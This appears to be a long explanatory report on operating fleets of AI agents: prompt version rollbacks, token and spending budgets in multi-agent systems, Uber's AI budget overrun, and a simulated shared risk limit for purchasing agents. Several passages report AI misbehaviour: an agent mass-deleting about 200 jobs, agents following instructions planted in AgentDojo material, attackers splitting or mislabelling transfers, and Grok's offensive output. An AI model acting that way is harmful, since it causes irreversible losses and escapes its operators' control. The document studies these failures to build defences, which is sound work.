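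Tools also have to match the prompt. Suppose the catalogue in the air filter example starts returning the price and the unit in separate fields, and a new prompt tells the price agent to pass on both. If the company restores the old prompt but keeps the new catalogue tool, the agent may go back to passing on only the price.

Anthropic's *Define your agent* deals with this by treating an agent as a single versioned configuration of its model, system prompt, tools, connections to outside services and reusable skills. This configuration excludes budgets and the rules in a company's own policy engine, so the company has to record which of them belong with each version.

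The one good reason not to restore last month's configuration in full is that doing so might undo a later safeguard, such as a payment limit the company tightened after a fraud. In that case, the company should create a new version with the old prompt and the new limit, and test it, since the two have never run together.

A pin also covers only what the company controls. Anthropic's three changes affected both Claude Code and the Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents. A company's agents could therefore start working differently even if the company hadn't changed its own instructions.

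### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent handling support tickets finishes each one in seconds and can use the new prompt on the next, but other agents work for hours. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research system whose lead agents and subagents run almost continuously and might be at any point in their work when engineers release an update. An agent whose instructions change halfway through a task may misread its own earlier notes or repeat a step it has already done.

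The Claude Code bug was an unplanned change in mid-session. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. A test of short, fresh sessions could not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

Anthropic uses "rainbow deployments" to avoid switching every research agent at once. Engineers run the old and new versions side by side and gradually move traffic to the new one. On Anthropic's later platform, according to *Managed Agents*, a session keeps the version it started with, so an update doesn't alter work already under way.

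Long tasks also change how a company should run a canary. Google advises running the trial for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If a purchasing task takes two days, a six-hour trial is too short to show how it ends. Google also recommends that all the workers on one unit come from the same group, either the canary or the control, so a lead agent and its subagents should all use the same version. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, and mixing versions would make such effects very hard to trace.

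Fixed sessions keep using a faulty prompt after the company has restored the old one. Suppose every task takes eight hours and new tasks start evenly through the day. If the company restores the old prompt at noon, half of the tasks then running on the faulty version will still be going at 4 p.m., and the last will finish at 8 p.m. The company has to decide whether to let them finish. A risk of wrong payments justifies interrupting them, though a slightly worse writing style may not.

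Anthropic's research system saves regular checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error. Restarting is expensive because the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Checkpoints help less when the error is a bad prompt. If the session used that prompt from the start, every checkpoint may contain work that the prompt spoiled, and someone has to check the work or start again.

### Version drift

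A company that runs prompt versions side by side can end up with more of them than it intended. If it releases a new prompt every day and some tasks take five days, it may have six versions running at once. *Canary Release* recommends keeping the number of versions as low as possible, and notes that staged releases are harder when the software is installed on users' computers.

Claude Code is software of this kind. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101 and had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116, but the fixes help only users who have installed those versions. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported finding the length limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. This is one user's report, and an outdated copy may explain it.

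Pins cause drift too, because a team can forget to update one and leave its agents on an old prompt. The registry should show the version each agent is running, which may differ from the version it was assigned. One outdated copy can cause serious losses, as happened to the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 when a single server missed an update.

### What remains after a rollback

Restoring a prompt changes only what agents do next. Code that Claude Code wrote between 16 and 20 April is still in customers' projects unless they have replaced it. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which restored some of their allowance but did not repair their work. After the May incident, many of Grok's replies had to be deleted separately, and by then people had already read them.

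Other agents may also have used the faulty output. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later. If a fault affected one task in 1,000 for four days in a fleet that runs 100,000 tasks a day, about 400 bad results would be scattered among 400,000. The company can use the version number in each trace to identify which runs to examine, but somebody still has to find and correct the affected orders, messages and database entries.

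In mid-July, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4, a new model, for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral meme in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. xAI had removed the faulty instructions the week before, but it had to change the prompts again because output from the old instructions was still on the web.

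## Token spending in Anthropic's multi-agent research system

Model providers charge by the token, usually at a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. A company can work out the cost of a single request fairly easily, but not the cost of a task, because the agent decides how many requests to make.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

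An agent decides how many steps to take, retries when a tool fails, and may start subagents that do the same. Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and reading costs $5 per million, a 10-step run costs about 28 cents and a 100-step run about $25, or 92 times as much. Providers discount text the model has recently read, so the real gap is smaller. Still, a budget based on the average number of steps will be too low, because a few long runs can account for most of the bill.

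The research firm Gartner, cited by Fortune (2026), estimates that agents can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange. The same article cites a WitnessAI survey in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. The survey covers AI projects in general, so it doesn't show how much of the overspending comes from agents.

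### How the research system starts subagents

Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in June 2025, answers questions that require many searches. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and saves the plan outside the conversation, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It usually starts three to five subagents at once. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its part of the task. The subagents search separately and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to start more. Once the lead agent has enough information, another agent adds the citations.

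Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, while a multi-agent system used 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, but people may have given the two systems different tasks. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports on a later Anthropic guide, in which multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to give several agents the same background, send messages between them, and summarize work when one agent hands it to another.

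The extra tokens improved the results. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

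Some of that gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, although one agent can hold only so much text at once.

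### Fifty subagents for a simple question

Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, carried on after they had enough information, and distracted one another with updates. Vague instructions made this worse. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

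Anthropic responded with rules in the prompt that match effort to the question:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents | divided by task |

If 50 subagents make only three calls each, a simple question takes 150 calls instead of at most ten. Anthropic credits the rules with preventing this kind of waste but gives no token counts from before and after it added them.

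### What Anthropic limits now

Anthropic has since brought the same pattern to other products and added limits outside the prompt. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. If Claude tries to start another while 20 are running, the attempt fails and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry.

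The limit applies to subagents running at the same time, with no limit on the total over a session. If each took five minutes, running 20 at a time would add up to 240 an hour. Resuming a finished subagent also bypasses the limit, and sessions in "ultracode" mode are exempt. Claude Code's workflows, in which a script decides which agents to start, do limit the total. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives the limit as 1,000 agents per run, with at most 16 at once.

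The research system's lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could delay everything. Subagents in Claude Code now run in the background by default. This saves time, but more of them can spend money while the user is doing something else.

### One budget for 31 agents

Suppose a company gives every agent a $10 cap and lets each one start up to five subagents. One agent and two levels of subagents can total 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents, which can together spend $310 without any of them exceeding its cap.

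| Levels of subagents | Agents | Total if each may spend $10 | Total if all share the task's $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | 6 | $60 | $10 |
| 2 | 31 | $310 | $10 |
| 3 | 156 | $1,560 | $10 |

Limits on children per agent multiply in the same way. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, allows five levels of subagents by default and five active children per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, there would be 3,906 agents. OpenClaw also limits how many run at once, which slows the growth but doesn't limit the total over time.

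Under an inherited budget, subagents spend the parent task's money instead of having separate budgets. The parent can divide that money in advance. With $10, the orchestrator might keep $2.50 and give five subagents $1.50 each. Each subagent could then keep 50 cents and give 20 cents to each of five subagents below it, and the total would still be $10. As with fixed allowances for groups of agents, one subagent may have to stop while another has money left.

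The alternative is a shared balance. Docker's tool for running agents uses one, and its manual, *Budget*, explains that separate allowances would let a run multiply its spending by starting more subagents. A shared balance wastes less, but a single subagent stuck in a loop can use up the whole balance. Docker lets users combine the two approaches by setting a ceiling for the whole run and smaller ones for particular agents.

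To enforce an inherited budget, the budget system must match each request to its task, which it can do using the trace identifier. If a subagent's software drops the identifier, the system may treat the subagent's work as a new task with its own $10 budget.

Spending can also multiply across tasks. Anthropic lets a company set a budget on a deployment, a stored setup that starts sessions repeatedly, but each session gets the full budget. A $20 budget on a deployment that starts 100 sessions a day therefore permits $2,000 a day. Docker's budgets also reset with each new session and, Docker warns, when the server restarts, even if the old conversation continues. Limiting the whole fleet's spending requires another budget that covers all sessions and keeps its balance after a restart.

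### Limits in the prompt, at the gateway and on the bill

Anthropic's effort rules are limits in the prompt. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a more precise kind, which gives the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. The model can use this to plan ahead, for example by ending a search in time to write up its findings. But Anthropic calls the countdown "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing.

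The countdown is also a poor measure of cost because it counts each piece of text only once, even if the model rereads it many times. In the 100-step run, the countdown would fall by 100,000 tokens while the model read about 5 million.

A limit at the gateway doesn't rely on the model's judgement, because the gateway adds up the cost so far and refuses the next request once the total reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a limit of this kind for agents on the company's platform. The platform continuously adds up tokens, web searches and running time, and checks the total before every model request. All agents in a session share one budget.

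This limit covers only costs the gateway tracks. The gateway prices everything at Anthropic's public rates, so a company with a discount reaches the cap before it has spent that much. Anthropic refuses to start a session that has a budget and includes a model without a public price. Docker runs the session and shows a warning, but counts the model's cost as zero.

The bill covers more than either of these. It includes agents that bypass the gateway, as long as they use an account the company pays for, and it reflects the prices the company actually pays. A finance team could use it to find the warehouse's unregistered scheduling agent. But the bill records money the company already owes, so a limit based on it can only stop further spending.

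A sensible arrangement uses the prompt to discourage waste, the gateway to stop runs that spend too much, and the bill to find what the gateway missed. The gateway matters most for a large fleet, because with thousands of agents even a rare failure to follow the prompt will happen every day.

### Metering delay and simultaneous spending

A spending limit based on old figures lets agents overspend until the figures are updated. At the nine-agent research demonstration's rate of $22 per agent-hour, 100 agents would spend $2,200 an hour. If the company's cost report is six hours behind, they can spend $13,200 before any of it appears in the report.

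Anthropic's platform updates its spending total continuously, so the delay is only about one request long. A request that is already running when the session reaches its cap will still finish. In the company's example, a session with a 50-cent budget stops at 53 cents. When agents run in parallel, the session can overshoot by up to one request per agent. If a session with a $5 budget has spent just under $5 when 20 agents each start a 30-cent request, it can end up spending close to $11.

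Agents can overspend any shared balance if they can read it before others have finished spending. Suppose $5 remains and 20 agents each check whether they can afford a $1 request. All 20 see enough money, and together they spend $20.

A stricter gateway would reserve money before each request. It would subtract the request's highest possible cost from the balance in a single operation that no other agent can interrupt, then return whatever the request didn't use. It can calculate that cost from the length of the input and a limit on the length of the reply. The disadvantage is that other agents can't use the reserved money. If requests usually cost 30 cents but might cost $1, only five agents can run at once on the last $5, even though the balance would probably pay for 16 requests.

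For tokens, the simpler method is usually good enough, because a small overshoot costs little and the company can allow for it when it sets the cap. An overshoot matters much more when agents make payments that can't be reversed.

### Work unfinished at the cap

A hard cap can stop a task just before it produces anything useful. If five research subagents finish their searches but use up the budget before the lead agent can write the report, the company has paid for nearly all the work and has nothing to give the user.

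When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic's platform pauses it and keeps its history and files. If someone raises the budget, the work resumes automatically. Docker ends the run and doesn't offer to continue, so users have to edit the configuration to raise the limit. Pausing is better for long tasks, although a task that reaches its cap at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning. Pausing can also leave other systems partly updated. If an agent has updated 60 of 100 prices in a catalogue, customers will see both old and new prices until somebody raises the budget or undoes the changes.

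The orchestrator can avoid some of this by reserving money for the last step, and it can deliver partial results with the gaps marked. In Claude Code's built-in research workflow, agents check one another's claims, and Anthropic says that if an error or a rate limit prevents a check, the report lists the claim as unverified. Reports could also list claims as unverified when the money runs out before they are checked.

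A countdown gives the model a chance to finish properly before it reaches the hard cap, but only if the budget is realistic. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a task, or do only a small part of it, when the budget is clearly too small. It advises developers to measure how many tokens a sample of tasks uses without a budget, and to start with a budget that 99% of them stay under. A company that set its hard cap at that level would still interrupt one task in 100, or 100 a day if it ran 10,000, and someone would have to decide which of those should get more money.

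### Uber's 2026 budget

The ride-hailing company Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). It had encouraged staff to use tools such as Claude Code as much as possible and ranked teams by usage. Bratton's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* quotes chief technology officer Praveen Neppalli Naga as saying "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". These accounts don't mention a runaway agent, and thousands of ordinary uses could have produced the same total.

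Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber then set a cap of $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool. Spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another, and The American Bazaar adds that employees can exceed the cap with permission. Total permitted spending grows with the number of employees and tools, just as it grows with the number of subagents when each has its own cap. At a company with 1,000 engineers using two tools each, Uber's caps would permit $3 million a month.

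Willison (2026) found Uber's overrun unsurprising because the company would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. On this view, the forecast was wrong, but the spending may have been justified. A hard cap at the original budget would have stopped useful work as well as waste.

By August, Naga was reporting that four times as many employees used the most advanced tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Uber had changed its default model, reused more previously processed text, and shown engineers their hourly spending. But Rogelberg (2026) points out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall. A lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill. Rogelberg cites figures from the consulting firm Bain showing that token costs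 halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which together would make total spending 2.75 times as high.

### Whether the extra agents are worth it

An expensive fleet can still be a good investment. If a chat costs 10 cents, then at Anthropic's ratios a single agent would cost 40 cents and a research team $1.50. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the team justifies the extra $1.10 by saving the user just over a minute more than the single agent would. It would almost certainly save that much on a question like the one about board members, which the single agent couldn't answer.

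This argument holds only if the extra agents do something useful, and the 50 subagents on a simple query did not. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that the link between heavier use of Claude Code and better products for customers was "not there yet". He allowed that Uber might be releasing more, so he was doubting the evidence as much as the value. Anthropic advises in *When to use multi-agent systems* that most teams don't need them, and this advice is more credible because Anthropic makes more money when customers use more tokens.

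A budget can limit the cost of a bad decision about agents without showing whether the decision was bad. To find out, a company could give a single agent and a team the same sample of tasks and the same dollar budget each, then compare the finished work.

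## Fifty purchasing agents and one shared risk limit

A supplier may refuse to take back an order, so a purchase limit has to apply before the order goes out. Mohammadi's simulation tests such a limit at an imaginary company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line, with a $50,000 cap on each order and another cap on how often it can order. The company will risk up to $250,000 in a trading day. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all 50 agents, and each has a good reason to buy immediately.

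If every agent placed one order at its cap, the company would commit $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule. Only part of that money is at risk, because the company can cancel some orders and get refunds on others. The $250,000 limit applies to exposure, the loss that could remain after the company has reversed everything it can.

The simulation uses no language models. In each of 1,000 time steps, every agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, which rises to 5% for 50 steps after the alert. That gives about 24 orders at ordinary times and 125 during the rush. The agents act together after the alert because the simulation is set up that way. Mohammadi tests this assumption separately on records of real agents.

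### What each order uses up

The irreversibility budget charges each action for its residual loss, which is what remains after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. A draft order that the company can cancel costs it almost nothing, while a signed long-term contract may cost it the full amount, so counting orders would be a poor way to measure risk. Because nobody knows the residual loss in advance, the charge is its 95th percentile, an amount that the loss will stay within 19 times out of 20.

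In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the loss is 52% of the value. The median order is about $15,000, so its charge against the limit is 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800. The $250,000 limit has room for 32 such orders. The average loss is $3,750 per order, or $120,000 in total, which is 48% of the limit.

| Charge per $15,000 order | Amount | Orders that fit | Average total loss |
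|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | $15,000 | 16 | $60,000 |
| 95th-percentile loss | $7,800 | 32 | $120,000 |
| Average loss | $3,750 | 66 | $247,500 |

Charging only the average loss would let the total exceed the limit nearly half the time, because actual losses vary. Charging the 95th percentile leaves a wide margin if the losses are independent, since the total for 32 orders then typically falls within about $12,000 of the $120,000 average. That margin is much less adequate if something makes all the losses rise together.

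Some harms, such as a data leak or an outage, are hard to express in dollars. Mohammadi suggests a company could keep separate budgets for these, but the simulation covers only money.

### Reserve, confirm and cancel

An agent can't set its own charge, because an attacker who took over the agent would set it to zero. Software outside the agents calculates the charge and keeps three balances: one for the agent, one for its workflow and one for the company that owns the fleet. When an agent proposes an order, the software adds the charge to the amount already reserved or spent on each balance. It refuses the order if any of the three totals would exceed its budget. Otherwise it reserves the charge on all three balances in a single operation.

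Suppose the company has reserved or spent $245,000 of its $250,000 limit. A $15,000 order would add $7,800 and bring the total to $252,800, so the software refuses it, even if that agent hasn't bought anything all day. Another agent could still place an order of up to about $9,600.

If the supplier accepts an order, the software counts the reservation as spent. If the order falls through, the software returns the reserved amount to the balances. Sometimes the outcome is unclear, for example when the connection fails just after an order goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only when the action definitely never started. If that is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. Its budgets cover computing resources such as model calls and file transfers, but the same rule would suit purchases.

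The software also has to know whose budget each request counts against. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic handles this in the systems that test and merge its code. A proxy attaches an identity to every request, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity. If agents could name themselves, one that had used up its budget could get a new budget by changing its name.

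An earlier proposal, Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026), also used the name "irreversibility budget". It gives each tool call by a military agent a score between 0 and 1, and the agent pauses for human approval once its total reaches a limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each but only 25 between them, so the group can run out before every drone has used its own allowance. Mohammadi's software instead refuses any action that would take the total over the limit.

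Charging for exposure also makes it pointless to split an order. In one simulated attack, the attacker broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual caps, and all of it went through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were. Charged at 52% of value, those pieces used about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and left almost nothing for legitimate orders. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget, or $12,500, reduced the attacker's total to $200,000.

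### Equal shares

The company could avoid keeping a shared balance by dividing the $250,000 equally among its 50 agents. Each would get $5,000, but the median order needs $7,800, so this rule would block more than half of orders, even on a day when only one agent wanted to buy. The largest order an agent could place would be $5,000 ÷ 0.52, or about $9,600. With 1,000 agents, each share would be $250, enough for an order of about $480.

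Sharing within small groups works better. Ten groups of five agents would get $25,000 each, enough for three median orders, and could place 30 orders in a rush, compared with 32 from a single shared balance. The drawback is more refusals on ordinary days, when the fleet proposes about 25 orders, or 2.5 per group. If every order were $15,000, about a quarter of the groups would propose a fourth order and have it refused, while with a single shared balance an order would be refused on only about 7% of such days.

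### Results from 300 runs

With only the individual caps, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the limit. As a rough check, about 149 orders with an average loss of $3,750 would lose $559,000. The simulated average is a little higher because a few large orders raise the mean above the median.

| Agents | Losses with individual caps, as a multiple of the limit | Losses with the shared budget |
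|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

The multiple rises from about 2.4 to 48 because a fleet 20 times as large loses 20 times as much, while Mohammadi kept the company's limit at $250,000. Raising the limit in proportion to the fleet would have kept the multiple at about 2.4, but a company can't absorb larger losses just because it starts more agents.

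The shared budget stayed within the limit in all 300 runs of the main test, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%. The result also depends on favourable conditions, because the simulation gives the software the correct distribution of losses and makes the losses independent of one another. Mohammadi acknowledges that using constructed prices makes the budget look safer than it might be in practice.

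### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker doesn't need to price each order. In the simulation, it stops all the agents once observed losses reach $250,000. With no delay in reporting losses, total losses ended at $257,500, or 1.03 times the limit, and the breaker allowed roughly twice as much buying as the shared budget did. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the rush itself, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, barely better than with no breaker.

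Delays are hard to avoid because a company may wait weeks to hear whether a supplier will give a refund. During the rush, 50 agents place 2.5 orders per step, so each step of delay costs about $9,400. The company could allow for a ten-step delay by setting the breaker to trip at about $156,000. With 1,000 agents, each step costs $187,500, and ten steps cost more than seven times the limit, so no threshold would be low enough.

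The breaker could instead monitor the value of orders, which the company knows immediately. But the breaker would need the same price estimates as the budget to turn that value into a likely loss.

Malhotra describes a real incident in which an Anthropic agent was deleting computing jobs that it believed nobody needed. One part of its command came out empty, so the command matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of about 20 engineers. Even with an alert at the first deletion, an engineer who took two minutes to respond would have been too late to stop the rest.

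A neighbouring team then built a check that blocks deletions above a fixed number per hour. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. The new limit applies separately to each type of resource and each section of the computing cluster, so agents working across many sections could still delete many resources in total.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a more general argument against relying on detection. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They prove that detection can't contain irreversible harm if no review can intercept the harmful action. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a system that refuses an order before it reaches the supplier, because that system intercepts the action. Their numerical parameters are illustrative.

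### The cost of refused orders

In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget allowed all the ordinary orders before the alert but only 14% of those in the rush. With 125 orders in the rush, it would allow about 18 and refuse 107. The limit is meant to refuse some orders, but these were sensible ones, and the simulation doesn't count the cost of losing them. If the company still needed the goods and later paid 10% more for them, refusing 107 orders of $15,000 would cost it about $160,000, which is more than the $120,000 it would lose on average by filling the budget.

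Once the rush has used up the budget, routine orders also have to wait for the next trading day. An authorised person can approve exceptions, which the software records separately so that they don't increase the ordinary budget. Allowing up to 50 exceptions per period let 93% of routine orders after the rush go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure. In another test, one rogue workflow used so much of the budget that only 48% of another workflow's orders went through. A $150,000 ceiling on each workflow raised that to 89%.

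The company could also set a budget above its real limit of $250,000, because the average loss on an order is well below the charge. This seems to work for budgets up to about $375,000. A $500,000 budget has room for 64 median orders, whose losses total $240,000 on average, and losses exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit. Actual losses can still exceed it, as they did in these tests:

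| Problem | Runs with losses over the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges set at half the correct amount | 32% |
| Final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Alert reduces average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, with charges raised 5 steps into the rush | 39% |
| Same, with charges raised 10 steps into the rush | no better than not raising them |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, so the first figure is close to the 33% above. The company gets no warning of the mistake, because the software still shows a balance within the limit. Overcharging is easier to notice. When charges were four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through, and staff would soon complain. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side.

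Labels matter because a refundable payment has a lower charge than a final one. In the second test, cooperating attackers labelled final transfers as refundable and moved up to $1 million. The proposed defence is to have the software choose the label, first from the tool the agent called and later from the receipt. When unsure, the software would use the matching category with the highest charge. The 77% figure shows what happens if that defence fails. Whoever maintains the list of categories therefore affects the risk as much as whoever sets the budget.

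Labeling actions is worth the effort when they differ widely. With a mix of refundable and final payments, a budget with correct labels allowed 1.8 times as much spending as one that charged every payment at full value. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the payment types became more alike.

Correlated losses are the most worrying problem for a fleet, because the event that makes every agent buy can also make every order harder to reverse. If 50 companies try to return the same part after a price spike, the supplier may stop giving refunds. When average recovery falls to 25%, a $15,000 order loses $11,250 on average, well above the $7,800 charged against the budget. Thirty-two such orders would fill the budget and lose $360,000. Not every simulation run exceeded the limit, probably because some orders went out before the alert and kept their normal recovery rate.

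The company could raise the charges once it noticed the change, but it would have to notice within about seven steps, because the budget has room for about 18 orders in the rush and agents propose 2.5 per step. A fleet of 1,000 agents would propose 50 orders in the first step.

A company that can't detect such changes in time could count the full value of any purchase prompted by a market alert against the shared risk limit. That would protect it from falling refunds, since an order in the simulation can't lose more than it cost, but the limit would allow only 16 median orders instead of 32.

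### Whether real agents act alike

Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether a shared trigger makes agents act together. The runs came from real language models, but in test environments.

The first benchmark, τ-bench, has agents serve simulated customers. Mohammadi took 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet. The task largely determined which lasting action the agent took, such as a refund or a deletion. Agreement between attempts was up to 198 standard deviations above what independent agents would produce. This agreement is weak evidence for the purchasing example, because agents that receive the same refund request should do the same thing.

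The second benchmark, AgentDojo, is more relevant. It hides malicious instructions in material that agents read while working on different tasks. Across 35 planted instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of the agents took the same lasting action, with a low of 48%. But Mohammadi sorted actions into broad groups such as "send" and "create", and if the comparison relies on those groups, two agents that sent quite different e-mails could count as acting alike. A price alert also differs from a planted instruction because it gives an agent a reason to buy without instructing it to.

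Neither benchmark records whether a supplier later refused a refund, so neither can show whether losses rise together. The evidence for correlated actions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the fall in recovery behind the 59% figure.

Experiments on freight purchasing come closer to the example. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose among 20 simulated trucking companies. The agents were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one company, which was the most frequent first choice for all three vendors' models. The agents couldn't see one another's choices, so they evidently reached the same conclusion from the same list. Demand later spread out as that company filled up and raised its prices.

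Mixing models from different vendors had no clear effect on this concentration. Showing each trucking company's remaining capacity reduced it by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. By analogy, purchasing agents might time their orders better if they could see how much of the shared budget remained, but the experiment didn't test that. The agents also had to ship something every day, so the results are better evidence of which supplier agents choose than of whether they all buy at once.

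Telling agents to behave differently from one another has limited effect. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked models and people to give a valid answer to an open question, such as naming a city. When pairs earned a reward for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Having the models list many valid answers and pick one at random helped. A purchasing system could similarly delay each order by a random interval. Total demand would be the same, but the company would have more time to spot the rush.

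Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more agents doesn't average out such shared tendencies. They first removed the part of each model's trading that corrected a wrong price. If what remains has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between N agents, the variance of the average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the fleet grows. For the seven models tested, a single model's variance was 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. By this formula, the variance would be about 0.0102 for 50 agents and 0.0100 for 1,000.

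More capable models were also more closely correlated, while sharing a maker made no significant difference. That result comes from only 21 pairs of models, but it raises doubts about Nagaraj and Lee's main recommendation to limit how many agents depend on any one model. Buying from several vendors may protect a company from one vendor's faulty update without making its agents react differently to the same news.

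Acting alike can help when the information is right. In simulated markets run by Ross and colleagues, prices tracked an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when all the models read the same false commentary, the average error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

The wording of the information agents receive can change how much a mixed fleet acts like a uniform one. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave news of layoffs at a company to 15 trading agents, five from each of three small open models. The five Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders when the announcement was purely factual and 57.4% when it also explained the layoffs. A registry that lists three models in equal numbers would not show this concentration.

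Agents that can see one another's choices may also copy them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents recommended songs after seeing how many recommendations each song already had. All 13 models moved away from the choices they made independently, most of them much further than people did in a similar earlier experiment. However, Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a 2025 experiment in which language models herded less than human professionals. More capable models copied less in the song experiment, although Ross and colleagues found them more alike in their own reasoning. A company can reduce copying by hiding agents' orders from one another, but that won't stop agents from reacting to the same alert.

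Malhotra gives an everyday example of a shared trigger. One morning, a single infrastructure failure broke dozens of test jobs at Anthropic, and an agent opened a separate investigation for each. Each investigation was reasonable by itself. An alarm on the hourly total alerted an engineer, and the team told the agent to look for a common cause first. The duplicates did little harm, so it was enough to catch them afterwards.

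### One balance on several machines

The bookkeeping is fast. On a single machine, Mohammadi measured a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge at all three levels, but the test kept the balances only in memory. A working system would also have to save every change and, if it ran on several machines, keep the balances consistent across them.

Suppose two data centres each hold a copy of the company's balance, and both copies show $10,000 left. If each centre allows a $7,800 charge at the same moment, together they spend $15,600, which is $5,600 too much. Simultaneous requests can overspend a token budget in the same way. To prevent this, the centres have to check with each other before allowing a charge.

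*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) explains when such checks are necessary. Machines can work independently if combining their results can never break the rule. Refunds pass this test because they only increase the available balance, but two purchases can each fit within the balance and together exceed it.

Checking takes time, mainly because messages have to travel between servers. Bailis and colleagues calculated that two servers in one data centre could agree on at most 1,125 transactions per second. Between Virginia and Oregon the maximum was 12 per second, and across eight regions around the world it was slightly over two.

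These speeds are probably adequate for purchasing. If the simulation's 1,000 steps cover an eight-hour day, each step lasts about 29 seconds, and even 1,000 agents in a rush would propose fewer than two orders per second. Anthropic's internal fleet is far busier, with a billion screened actions in a month, or more than 370 per second. That is too many for a single balance shared between distant regions. But only actions with lasting effects need to go through the balance, and those were 22% of tool calls in Mohammadi's benchmark records.

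The company can reduce the checking by giving each data centre part of the budget in advance. With $125,000, each centre could approve 16 median orders and would need to contact the other only when it ran low. If the connection failed, each could keep buying until its own share was gone. Without this split, the company would have to stop all purchases during the failure or accept that both centres might spend the same money.

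## An information barrier between two agents

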